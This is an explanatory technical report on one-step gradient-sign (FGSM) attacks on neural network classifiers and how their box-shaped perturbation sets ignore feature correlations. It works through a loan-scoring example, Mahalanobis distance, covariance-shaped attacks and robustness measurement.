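# One-step gradient-sign attacks and correlated input features: measuring how robust a neural network is

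## Robustness tests and the one-step gradient-sign attack

A robustness test of a neural network measures how often its answers stay correct after small changes to its inputs. The one-step gradient-sign attack searches for harmful changes using little computation. It calculates whether increasing or decreasing each input feature would raise the network's error, then moves every feature by the same small amount in its error-raising direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on images. Others have since applied it to malware, credit records and measurements of particle collisions, where the features often depend on one another in ways that the attack does not account for.

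### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers, the features, and returns a class. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and has four features to go on: income, existing debt, years in the present job, and late payments. The bank rescales each feature so that zero stands for the average applicant and one unit for one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around an average. A very simple classifier then computes a score:

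s = 2 × income − 1 × debt + 0.5 × years − 1.5 × late payments

A positive score means the model predicts repayment. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability of repayment. An applicant with the features (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) gets a score of 0.85 and a probability of about 0.70. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of weighted sums, with simple nonlinear functions between them. When there are more than two classes, the last step is usually the softmax function, which converts one score per class into probabilities that add up to one. The network then predicts the most probable class.

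The loss, written J, is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the applicant repays, the loss here is 0.356. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases and the others stay fixed. For this applicant it is (−0.60, 0.30, −0.15, 0.45), so, for example, more income lowers the loss and more debt raises it. In a large network, backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

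The attack is a single step that moves each feature by 0.2 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The features become (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), the score drops to −0.15, and the probability of repayment falls to 0.46, so the classifier predicts default. The loss rises from 0.356 to 0.771.

### Adversarial examples and the allowed set

The altered applicant is an adversarial example. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the usual formal definition, in which a changed input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if its distance from x is at most some small number ε and the classifier gets x′ wrong. Many papers also require that the classifier gets x right, while some require only that it assigns x and x′ to different classes. The definition assumes that so small a change leaves the true class the same. This is safe enough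 for a faint change to a photograph, but less safe for the loan applicant, whose real prospects may have changed along with the figures.

Such inputs are older than deep learning. Researchers were already constructing them against linear spam filters in 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found them for neural networks by running an optimiser on the input. The optimiser that Szegedy's group used was slow, which was much of the reason researchers wanted a fast method.

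The allowed set is the collection of all changes δ that a test permits, and the budget ε fixes its size. Most tests define the set with a norm, a measure of the length of a change. Two norms matter here:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. For the loan applicant the change was (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2), so its ℓ∞ norm is 0.2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the same change it is 0.4.

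The changes with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε form a box, in which each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the features together, so a large change to one leaves less room to change the rest. The two norms can differ greatly when there are many features. For example, changing each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit by 0.25 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25 and an ℓ2 norm of 7.

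Goodfellow and colleagues justified the box by the precision of the measuring device. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if the difference at every pixel is too small for the camera to record. This argument applies to a very small budget and to features that all come from the same kind of sensor.

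The sign step is a white-box attack, one that assumes full knowledge of the system, because computing the gradient requires the network's architecture and weights. Real attackers seldom know this much, but NIST explains that testers assume they do in order to see how the system performs against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model and can at most query it and read its outputs.

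### Deriving the sign step

In symbols, the attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and sign replaces each of its entries by +1, −1 or 0. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, print the formula with a minus sign. They describe a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, whereas the version above is untargeted and raises the loss for the right one.

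The formula follows from one approximation. Near x, treat the loss as linear and write g₁, …, gₙ for the entries of the gradient:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The task is to make the sum on the right as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Because the box limits each feature separately, one can maximise each term separately too. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, and the choice that attains it is δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Put together, these choices are ε times the sign vector, and the predicted rise in the loss is

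ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

which is the budget times the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Lecture notes from MIT by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, carry out the same calculation for a linear score with weights w, where the shift comes to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the loan example that is 0.2 × 5 = 1, exactly the distance from 0.85 to −0.15.

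The loss rose by 0.415 rather than the 0.30 predicted by the linear formula, because the logarithm steepens as the probability falls. The sign step still raises this classifier's loss the most, because the loss depends on the input only through the score and always rises when the score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression in general, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change in the box. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because its gradient can be quite different a short way from x, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the rest of the box. Iterated attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

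The step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient's entries. In the example, years in the job has a quarter of the influence of income, yet both features move by 0.2. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes this as an assumption that the attack has the same strength in every feature dimension. Given the box, moving every feature to its limit is right because stopping short would do less damage, so the objection about correlated features is to the box itself.

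### Why tiny changes add up

For a linear score with n weights of average size m, the sign step shifts the score by εmn. The budget per feature stays put while the shift grows with the number of features. Take ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1. With four features the score moves by 0.004. With 784 pixels it moves by 0.784. The image classifier Inception v3, which Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, and a linear score over that many inputs would move by 268. In none of these cases has any feature changed by more than a hundredth of a unit. (Real weights tend to be smaller where there are more inputs, which slows the growth. If they shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the shift still grows as √n.)

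Random noise of the same size changes the score far less than the sign step does, because the contributions from individual features mostly cancel out. If each of 784 features moves up or down by 0.01 with equal probability, and all the weights have size 0.1, the typical shift in the score is 0.028, one twenty-eighth of the shift from the sign step. A network whose output barely changes under random noise can therefore still fail under attack.

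Goodfellow and colleagues also used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that designers make networks behave almost linearly because that makes them easy to train, and that near-linear behaviour in high dimension is enough to produce adversarial examples. Until then, people had attributed these examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

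| Classifier | Data | Budget ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with very high confidence in its wrong answers. Radial basis function units respond only to inputs close to a stored centre, so they are far from linear. A network of these units still got more than half the digits wrong, but with almost no confidence, as the linear account would predict. Averaging over twelve maxout networks hardly helped, with an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

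The perturbation budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are on different scales. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range and far above any limit of camera precision. The paper justifies this budget on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper's best-known picture shows GoogLeNet changing its classification of a single photograph at ε = 0.007 and gives no error rate.

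Later measurements fit the linear account fairly well. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an input to an adversarial example for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The score of the target class changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9.

### Robust accuracy is an upper limit

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. After the sign step, the maxout network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 10.6%. Testers would like to know a stricter measure, the share of inputs that stay correct under every change in the allowed set. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines robustness this way and notes that checking every allowed change is, in general, computationally intractable. Testers therefore run an attack and count its failures. A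 success proves that a harmful change exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out, because a better search might have found one.

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, and an attack then causes errors on 300 of those. The share of inputs on which the network is both correct and robust is at most 65%. A stronger attack may lower this upper bound, but no attack can raise it. A lower bound has to come from verification, which uses mathematical relaxations to prove that no allowed change to a particular input makes the network misclassify it. If a verifier succeeds for 400 inputs, the true share is between 40% and 65%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for the proved lower bound, whereas this report uses it for the upper bound.

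A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. A defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. They write that the sign attack "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal", and that it was not meant to find the smallest harmful change. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, advised against ever using it as the only attack in an evaluation.

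The attack's speed also made it useful for adversarial training, which attacks the network's inputs during training and teaches the network the correct labels for the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as choosing the weights that minimize the average loss, where the loss for each input is the largest that any allowed change can produce. The sign step gives a quick estimate of that largest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on attacked ones, and recomputed the attacks as the network's weights changed. A maxout network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its confidence on the digits it still got wrong averaged 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

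The 17.9% error rate comes from the same attack that the network had trained on, and the paper contains evidence that this was not the worst case. When Goodfellow and colleagues computed the attacked digits on the older, undefended network and tested the trained network on them, the error rate was 19.6%. Changes computed without any access to the trained network therefore did slightly more damage than the white-box attack on it.

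### Covariance and Mahalanobis distance

The box treats features as unrelated, but they do vary together, and covariance and correlation measure how. The variance of a feature is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two features is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together and low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units.

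Suppose the bank has twenty past customers. Nine have income and debt both one unit above average, nine have both one unit below, one has income one unit above and debt one unit below, and one has the reverse. The product of the two signed distances from average is +1 for eighteen customers and −1 for two, so the covariance is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8. Because each feature has a variance of 1, the correlation is also 0.8. The covariance matrix, usually written Σ, is a table of all the variances and covariances.

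Mahalanobis distance uses this matrix to measure a change relative to the spread of the data:

d(δ) = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary Euclidean distance after a rescaling that gives every direction the same spread and removes the correlations. A step of a given length therefore counts as shorter in a direction in which customers differ a lot than in one in which they hardly differ. Lowering both income and debt by 0.2 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 0.21. Lowering income by 0.2 and raising debt by 0.2, as the sign step did to the loan applicant, gives 0.63. The two changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the sign step is three times as long in Mahalanobis distance, which takes the bank's own records into account.

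## What the sign step leaves out when features are correlated

The complaint that the sign step "ignores correlations" can mean four different things.

- The step discards the relative sizes of the partial derivatives. A score with weights 2 and −1 and a score with weights 200 and −0.01 get exactly the same step.
- A single gradient contains no information about interactions, where changing two features together does more or less damage than the two separate changes would suggest. Attacks that take many steps can pick up some of this.
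- The step makes no use of the covariance of the data. A combination of changes that occurs all the time and one that almost never occurs count as equally small.
- The step can break exact relations between features. If a record lists card debt, mortgage debt and their total, adding the same amount to all three leaves a total that no longer matches its parts.

The sign step discards the sizes of the derivatives and ignores the covariance between features. A linear score with two correlated features isolates these two omissions, because the score has no interactions and the features have no exact relation that the step could violate. People often confuse the two omissions because a step that restores the sizes of the derivatives seems to fix both.

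### The best step under three allowed sets

A linear score has the form s = w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding δ to x changes the score by w·δ, whatever x is. An attacker who wants a higher score therefore looks for the δ in the allowed set with the largest w·δ, which depends on the set's shape. An attacker who wants a lower score reverses every step below.

For the box, the answer is the familiar ε·sign(w), with a rise of ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

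The ℓ2 ball contains all changes δ of Euclidean length at most ε. The change in score, w·δ, equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as w. The best step is therefore εw/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, and it raises the score by ε‖w‖. This scaled-gradient step moves a feature with twice the weight twice as far.

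The covariance-shaped set contains all changes with a Mahalanobis distance of at most ε, so that δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε². A change of variables turns this into the ℓ2 problem. Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and write δ = Σ^½u. Then δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is just the squared length of u, so u ranges over an ordinary ball, and w·δ equals (Σ^½w)·u. The best u points along Σ^½w. Multiplying by Σ^½ to get back to δ gives

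δ = εΣw / √(wᵀΣw)

and the score rises by ε√(wᵀΣw).

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one feature and the score, so the step moves a feature up if it tends to be high when the score is high. The quantity √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the score across the data, so an attacker with a budget of ε can shift the score by up to ε standard deviations. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same expression for the worst-case shift of a linear classifier, apart from a factor for the number of features. It keeps the matrix that shapes the attack separate from the covariance of the data, since an attacker doesn't have to follow the correlations in the data.

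All three steps follow the same rule, which selects the change of length 1 with the largest inner product with the gradient. The choice of norm determines which changes have length 1. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) develops this rule for training network weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, follows this rule as a sign method when its running averages are switched off.

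A step is optimal only relative to a set of allowed perturbations. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proves that, for a linear model, any given attack is optimal under some Mahalanobis constraint. For the sign step, we can construct this constraint from uncorrelated features in which feature i has variance 1/|wᵢ|, because then Σw = sign(w). The sign step is thus the covariance-shaped step for data without correlations in which the most influential features vary the least.

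For a deep network, the gradient of the loss at x replaces w, under the same linear approximation as before. The covariance-shaped step still needs only one backward pass and a multiplication by Σ.

### Income and debt

Take the bank's first two features, income and debt, with their weights of 2 and −1. Each has a variance of 1. Let the correlation be 0.9, so that customers with high incomes usually have large debts as well. Then

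Σw = (1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1, 0.9 × 2 − 1 × 1) = (1.1, 0.8)

The covariance-shaped step raises debt, even though more debt lowers the score. Among these customers, higher income usually comes with higher debt, so the allowed set permits only a small rise in income unless debt rises too. The added debt lowers the score somewhat, but it lets the attacker raise income much further. At a Mahalanobis length of 1, the sign step raises income by only 0.22 and lowers debt by 0.22. The covariance-shaped step raises income by 0.93 and debt by 0.68.

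The table gives the rise in the score per unit of length, with length measured in each of the three ways.

| Step | Direction (income, debt) | Per unit of ℓ∞ length | Per unit of ℓ2 length | Per unit of Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, −1) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 0.67 |
| Scaled gradient | (2, −1) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| Covariance-shaped | (1.1, 0.8) | 1.27 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

Each step does best by the measure that defines its own allowed set. By the Mahalanobis measure, the scaled gradient, which keeps the sizes of the derivatives, improves on the sign step by 11%, while the step that uses the covariance improves on it by 76%. The scaled gradient gains less because it still raises income and lowers debt, a direction in which the data hardly vary. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both features rise together and 0.1 along the diagonal where they move apart.

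The disagreement grows with the correlation. If the correlation is ρ, the entry of Σw for debt is 2ρ − 1, so the covariance-shaped step lowers debt when ρ is below 0.5, leaves it unchanged when ρ is 0.5, and raises it when ρ is above 0.5. When ρ is 0, the covariance-shaped step is the same as the scaled-gradient step.

Another weakness of the scaled gradient is that it depends on the units of each feature, which matters for tables of data with mixed units. Suppose the bank starts to record income in units half as large. The numbers double, the weight on income drops from 2 to 1, and every prediction stays the same. The scaled-gradient step now moves both features equally in the new units, which is the direction (0.5, −1) in the old units. It therefore changes income half as much as debt, where before it changed income twice as much. So the relative sizes of partial derivatives are informative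 only when the features are on comparable scales. The covariance-shaped step is the same in either set of units, because Σ changes together with the weights.

### The case for the box

For a linear score, the sign step is the optimal attack within the box, however strongly the features are correlated. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25, the highest error rate any perturbation in that box could cause.

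A proof of robustness over the box also covers every correlated change within it. If no change of up to 0.2 per feature can reverse the bank's decision, then raising income by 0.2 and debt by 0.15 cannot reverse it either. That change follows the covariance-shaped direction and raises the score by 0.25, whereas the sign step raises it by 0.6. When every feature has a variance of 1, no change in a covariance-shaped set with budget ε moves any single feature by more than ε. The whole set therefore fits inside the box with the same ε, and a proof over that box covers the set without requiring knowledge of the covariance.

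Passing one sign-step attack doesn't guarantee that a deep network is robust throughout the box. The attack tests only one corner of the box, and for a 28 × 28 image the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits. All the correlated changes in the box remain untested.

Even a full guarantee does not cover large coherent changes, because they lie outside the box. A covariance-shaped step of Mahalanobis length 0.5 raises income by 0.47, debt by 0.34 and the score by 0.59. The sign step at ε = 0.2 raises the score by about as much, 0.6, but has a Mahalanobis length of 0.89. The coherent change is therefore more typical of the bank's records, yet a test with a box of 0.2 excludes it. Similarly, brightening a whole photograph by a tenth of the range moves each pixel by about 25/255, which exceeds the usual limit of 8/255 in tests on CIFAR-10.

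A tester could enlarge the box to 0.5 to include the coherent change. The sign step would then shift the score by 1.5, although no change in the covariance-shaped set with the same budget shifts it by more than 0.59. A classifier could therefore fail the larger test only because of feature combinations that never occur. This is the core of the objection from particle physics, where *Shapes are not enough* (2026) requires an attack to leave correlations nearly unchanged.

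### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem about this mismatch in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their model has two equally common classes, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, a linear score with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ.

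In the bank example, suppose income and debt average (1.1, 0.8) for customers who repay and (−1.1, −0.8) for customers who default. Within each group, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then Σ⁻¹μ = (2, −1), the same weights as before. Customers who repay have more debt on average than those who default. But among customers with the same income, those with less debt are more likely to repay, so the weight on debt is negative.

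The attacker in the theorem changes an input to make it less probable under the Gaussian for its own class, and incurs a penalty for the Euclidean length of the change. A constant C sets the size of the penalty. (The theorem as printed uses the length, but the proof uses the squared length, and the result holds for that version.) Let σ₁, …, σ_d be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the data along its principal directions. Up to a constant factor, the average rise in the loss is then

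(Cσ₁/(Cσ₁ − 1))² + … + (Cσ_d/(Cσ_d − 1))² − d

provided that C is larger than 1/σ for even the smallest eigenvalue. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. In other words, an attacker who measures changes by Euclidean length does the least harm when the data vary equally in every direction.

The covariance matrix of the bank's data has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. With C = 20, the formula gives 3.05, about fourteen times the 0.22 it would give for two uncorrelated features with the same total variance. Nearly all of the 3.05 comes from the direction in which the data vary least, where income and debt move in opposite directions. A change in that direction can be small by the attacker's measure but large relative to the spread of the data.

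The theorem concerns an ℓ2 attacker and the likelihood of the data, so a separate calculation is needed to find when an attack in the box causes a wrong prediction. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) provides it. An attack in the box can reverse a linear classifier's prediction if ε times the sum of the absolute weights is at least the absolute value of the score. For the weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, every input with a score within 0.3 of zero is therefore vulnerable. If the inputs follow a single Gaussian centred on zero, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the score has a standard deviation of 1.18 and 20% of inputs are vulnerable. The share is 11% with no correlation and 8% with a correlation of −0.9. With the same attack, classifier and budget, the success rate therefore depends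 heavily on the covariance, which the sign step doesn't use.

The choice of allowed set can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In the two-class version of the bank's data, for example, we can compare the best classifier with one that uses only income.

| Test | Weights (2, −1) | Income alone |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 86% |
| Box, ε = 0.2 | 75% | 82% |
| Covariance-shaped set, ε = 0.5 | 75% | 73% |

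The classifier that ignores debt is more robust under the box. The more accurate classifier stays ahead under the covariance-shaped set at any budget ε, because the attack reduces every linear classifier's margin by the same ε standard deviations. In this simple model, a covariance-shaped test therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary accuracy. The box test adds information, but whether it is useful depends on whether a real attacker could change income without also changing debt.

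Ilyas and colleagues also worked out how training against an ℓ2 attacker changes the classifier. It learns the correct means but replaces the covariance matrix with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that falls, roughly, as the attacker's budget grows. The result is a blend of the data's geometry and the attacker's. With λ = 10, the bank's eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 become 2.10 and 0.26, and the weights change from (2, −1) to about (1.03, −0.12). The classifier has almost stopped using debt. Such protection need not always reduce accuracy, however. In the model that Tanner and colleagues study, defending some directions involves a trade-off with accuracy and defending others does not.

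A mismatch can also arise when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, if the attacker's norm weights them unequally. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives an example with two such features and a Mahalanobis norm that weights one far more heavily than the other. As this imbalance grows, every predictor that ordinary gradient descent passes through becomes arbitrarily worse than the most robust one.

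An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggests that attacks along narrow directions can exploit patterns that help to predict an image's class. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The alterations must therefore have contained such predictive patterns. A test restricted to changes that resemble the main variation in the data could miss a network's dependence on them.

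The covariance-shaped step has the opposite problem because it may change the true class. In the two-class Gaussian model, Σw equals μ, so the step moves an input directly from one class towards the other. For the average defaulter, a step of Mahalanobis length 1.18 reaches the decision boundary, and a step of length 2.37 produces the average repayer. A changed prediction for that second input is not a failure of the classifier. Vilucchio and colleagues call an attack consistent if it changes the prediction but not the true score. When the true score is linear, a consistent change must be at right angles to the true weights. If the model's weights are proportional to the true ones, no consistent attack exists at any budget, so every reversed prediction that a tester finds involves a change in the true score.

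### Correlations in image attacks

Image data vary much less evenly across directions than the bank's two features do. One measure of this is the participation ratio, the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of features when the data vary equally in all directions and falls to 1 when they vary along a single line. For income and debt it is 1.10 out of a possible 2. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a ratio of about 10 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. A sign step with random signs would have, on average, only 0.3% of its squared length in any given ten directions.

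Salvatore and colleagues compared this with the images that a standard network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence, and found a ratio of about 3,060. They generated those images by following the gradient from random noise, so much of the spread comes from the starting points. Still, the network classified the images with high confidence, and its robust accuracy was 0% against the box with ε = 8/255.

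Using the full covariance matrix Σ also takes a lot of memory and computation as images get larger. Σ has about 9.4 million entries for CIFAR-10 and about 23 billion for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. The covariance-shaped step needs only Σ, but measuring a change by its Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of Σ, which is unstable when the data hardly vary in most directions.

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) examined whether better attacks produce more natural correlations. The team trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, attacked every test image and computed the covariance matrix of the resulting changes. One-step and iterated sign attacks gave almost identical matrices, and both lacked the long-range correlations between pixels found in the photographs. The iterated attack was nevertheless clearly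 stronger. At ε = 4/255, an ordinarily trained network with 84.0% accuracy on clean images kept 32.4% under the one-step attack and 17.0% under the iterated one. The matrices are averages over the test set, so the two attacks may still have changed individual images quite differently.

Roth and colleagues then built an attack with long-range correlations, using random Gaussian noise. The correlation between the noise at two pixels a distance r apart is e^(−r/ζ) within a colour channel and half that between channels. They tried decay lengths ζ of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels, where ζ is the distance over which the correlation falls to about 37% of its starting value. They scaled each draw by a strength ε between 0.01 and 0.7, drew 100 samples for each test image, and counted the image as correct only if the network classified the worst of them correctly.

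They used this attack to compare two ways of making a network less sensitive during training. Both add a penalty to the loss, ½gᵀMg, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class. Plain gradient regularisation uses the identity matrix for M. Structured gradient regularisation uses the covariance matrix of adversarial changes. The penalty is half the square of the gain that an attacker with a budget of 1 would get, to first order, in the ℓ2 ball or in the set shaped by M. With a decay length of about 16 and ε = 0.3, the structured version had an accuracy more than 25% higher than the plain one. They also repeated the test with noise that had the covariance of the CIFAR-10 training images:

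| Training | Accuracy under noise with the data's covariance, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5% |
| Plain gradient regularisation | 48.7% |
| Training on long-range correlated noise | 57.9% |
| Structured gradient regularisation | 65.8% |

So coherent changes can seriously reduce a network's accuracy without using its gradient. A hundred random draws are a weak search in 3,072 dimensions, and an attack that followed Σg could well lower all four figures. Resistance to this noise also did not extend to attacks within the box. Under the iterated sign attack at ε = 8/255, a separately tuned network with structured regularisation classified 10.0% of images correctly, compared with 11.2% for the ordinary network.

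A later attack uses a different kind of correlation, between the loss gradient's values at neighbouring pixels. In *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) considered an attacker who can query the loss but can't compute its gradient. Estimating the gradient one pixel at a time would take far too many queries. They noticed that the gradient at one pixel tends to resemble the gradient at its neighbours, and that this pattern is similar from image to image. They therefore modelled the gradient as a Gaussian Markov random field, a Gaussian distribution whose inverse covariance matrix has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and for nearby pixels. The model has only a few parameters, which they fitted for the ImageNet classifiers with ten queries on each of ten separate images.

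To attack a new image, the method adds a few smooth wave patterns to it, one at a time, and records how the loss changes. It combines these measurements with the fitted model to estimate the whole gradient, then takes a single sign step. The wave patterns are the eigenvectors of the modelled covariance matrix, so the fast Fourier transform keeps the calculation manageable.

On MNIST, this black-box attack overtook the ordinary sign step after about 75 queries, even though the sign step uses the exact gradient. A version that assumed no correlation between pixels stayed behind the sign step. Sahu and colleagues attribute the advantage to structure learned from other images. The wave patterns may also have helped by sampling the loss at some distance from the image, where the exact local gradient can be a poor guide.

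The next attacks were on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per photograph. The methods compared included NES, which estimates the gradient from random probes, and the Parsimonious attack, which searches over combinations of pixel changes.

| Network | NES: success, average queries | Parsimonious: success, average queries | Markov random field: success, average queries |
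|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 72.52%, 453 | 99.06%, 165 | 95.17%, 57 |
| ResNet50 | 55.65%, 464 | 97.33%, 179 | 92.01%, 84 |
| Inception v3 | 45.03%, 448 | 79.89%, 254 | 75.03%, 170 |

The Markov random field attack needed the fewest queries on all three networks, although Parsimonious succeeded more often when it could use the full thousand queries. The covariance in the Markov random field attack describes the network's gradients and doesn't show which pixel changes occur together in photographs. The attack still moves every pixel up or down by 0.05, so it can't make any coherent change larger than that.

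## Deciding which changes to the input count

Before running an attack, a tester has to choose which changes to the input to allow, and this choice can matter as much as the network. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) took one spam detector, set the budget to 0.3, and tried to prove for each of 1,000 spam accounts that no allowed change could make the detector accept it as legitimate. The proof succeeded for 34.7% of the accounts when the set of allowed changes treated all features alike, and for 80.2% when the set was covariance-shaped. The budget was 0.3 in both cases, but the two sets measured the size of a change differently.

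### Units and limits for single features

How much change a budget of 0.05 allows depends on how the tester scales the features. Two common methods are standardisation, which the bank already uses, and min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value of each feature to 0 and the highest to 1. Suppose incomes at the bank have a standard deviation of 30,000 and range from 0 to 1,000,000 because of one very rich applicant. A box with ε = 0.05 then lets an attacker change an income by up to 50,000 under min-max scaling, but only 1,500 under standardisation. Erdemir and colleagues standardise their data because of such outliers, and they note that standardised features can still have very different ranges.

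An ℓ2 budget also depends on the number of columns. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the longest possible change to n features has an ℓ2 length of √n. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses a budget of 0.2 for a loan table with 47 columns and 4 for a network traffic table with 756, or about 3% and 15% of the longest possible change.

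Most tables store a category such as "rents", "owns" or "has a mortgage" as one column per option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. A sign step turns (1, 0, 0) into something like (0.9, 0.1, −0.1), which no applicant could have. Switching category changes two columns by 1 each, which has an ℓ2 length of 1.41, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 rules out every switch, even though an applicant may find it easy to tick a different box.

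Once the units are settled, the tester can give each feature its own limit. Erdemir and colleagues write all their allowed sets in one form,

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. If Ω is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary ball. If Ω has other numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a change to feature i alone can be as large as ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so a large entry means a tight limit. Their toy example has two features and two classes of points. A limit of 0.5 in every direction leaves a gap that the training does not protect along the second feature, and a limit of 0.8 makes the protected regions of the two classes overlap along the first. Limits of 0.5 and 0.8 for the respective features avoid both problems.

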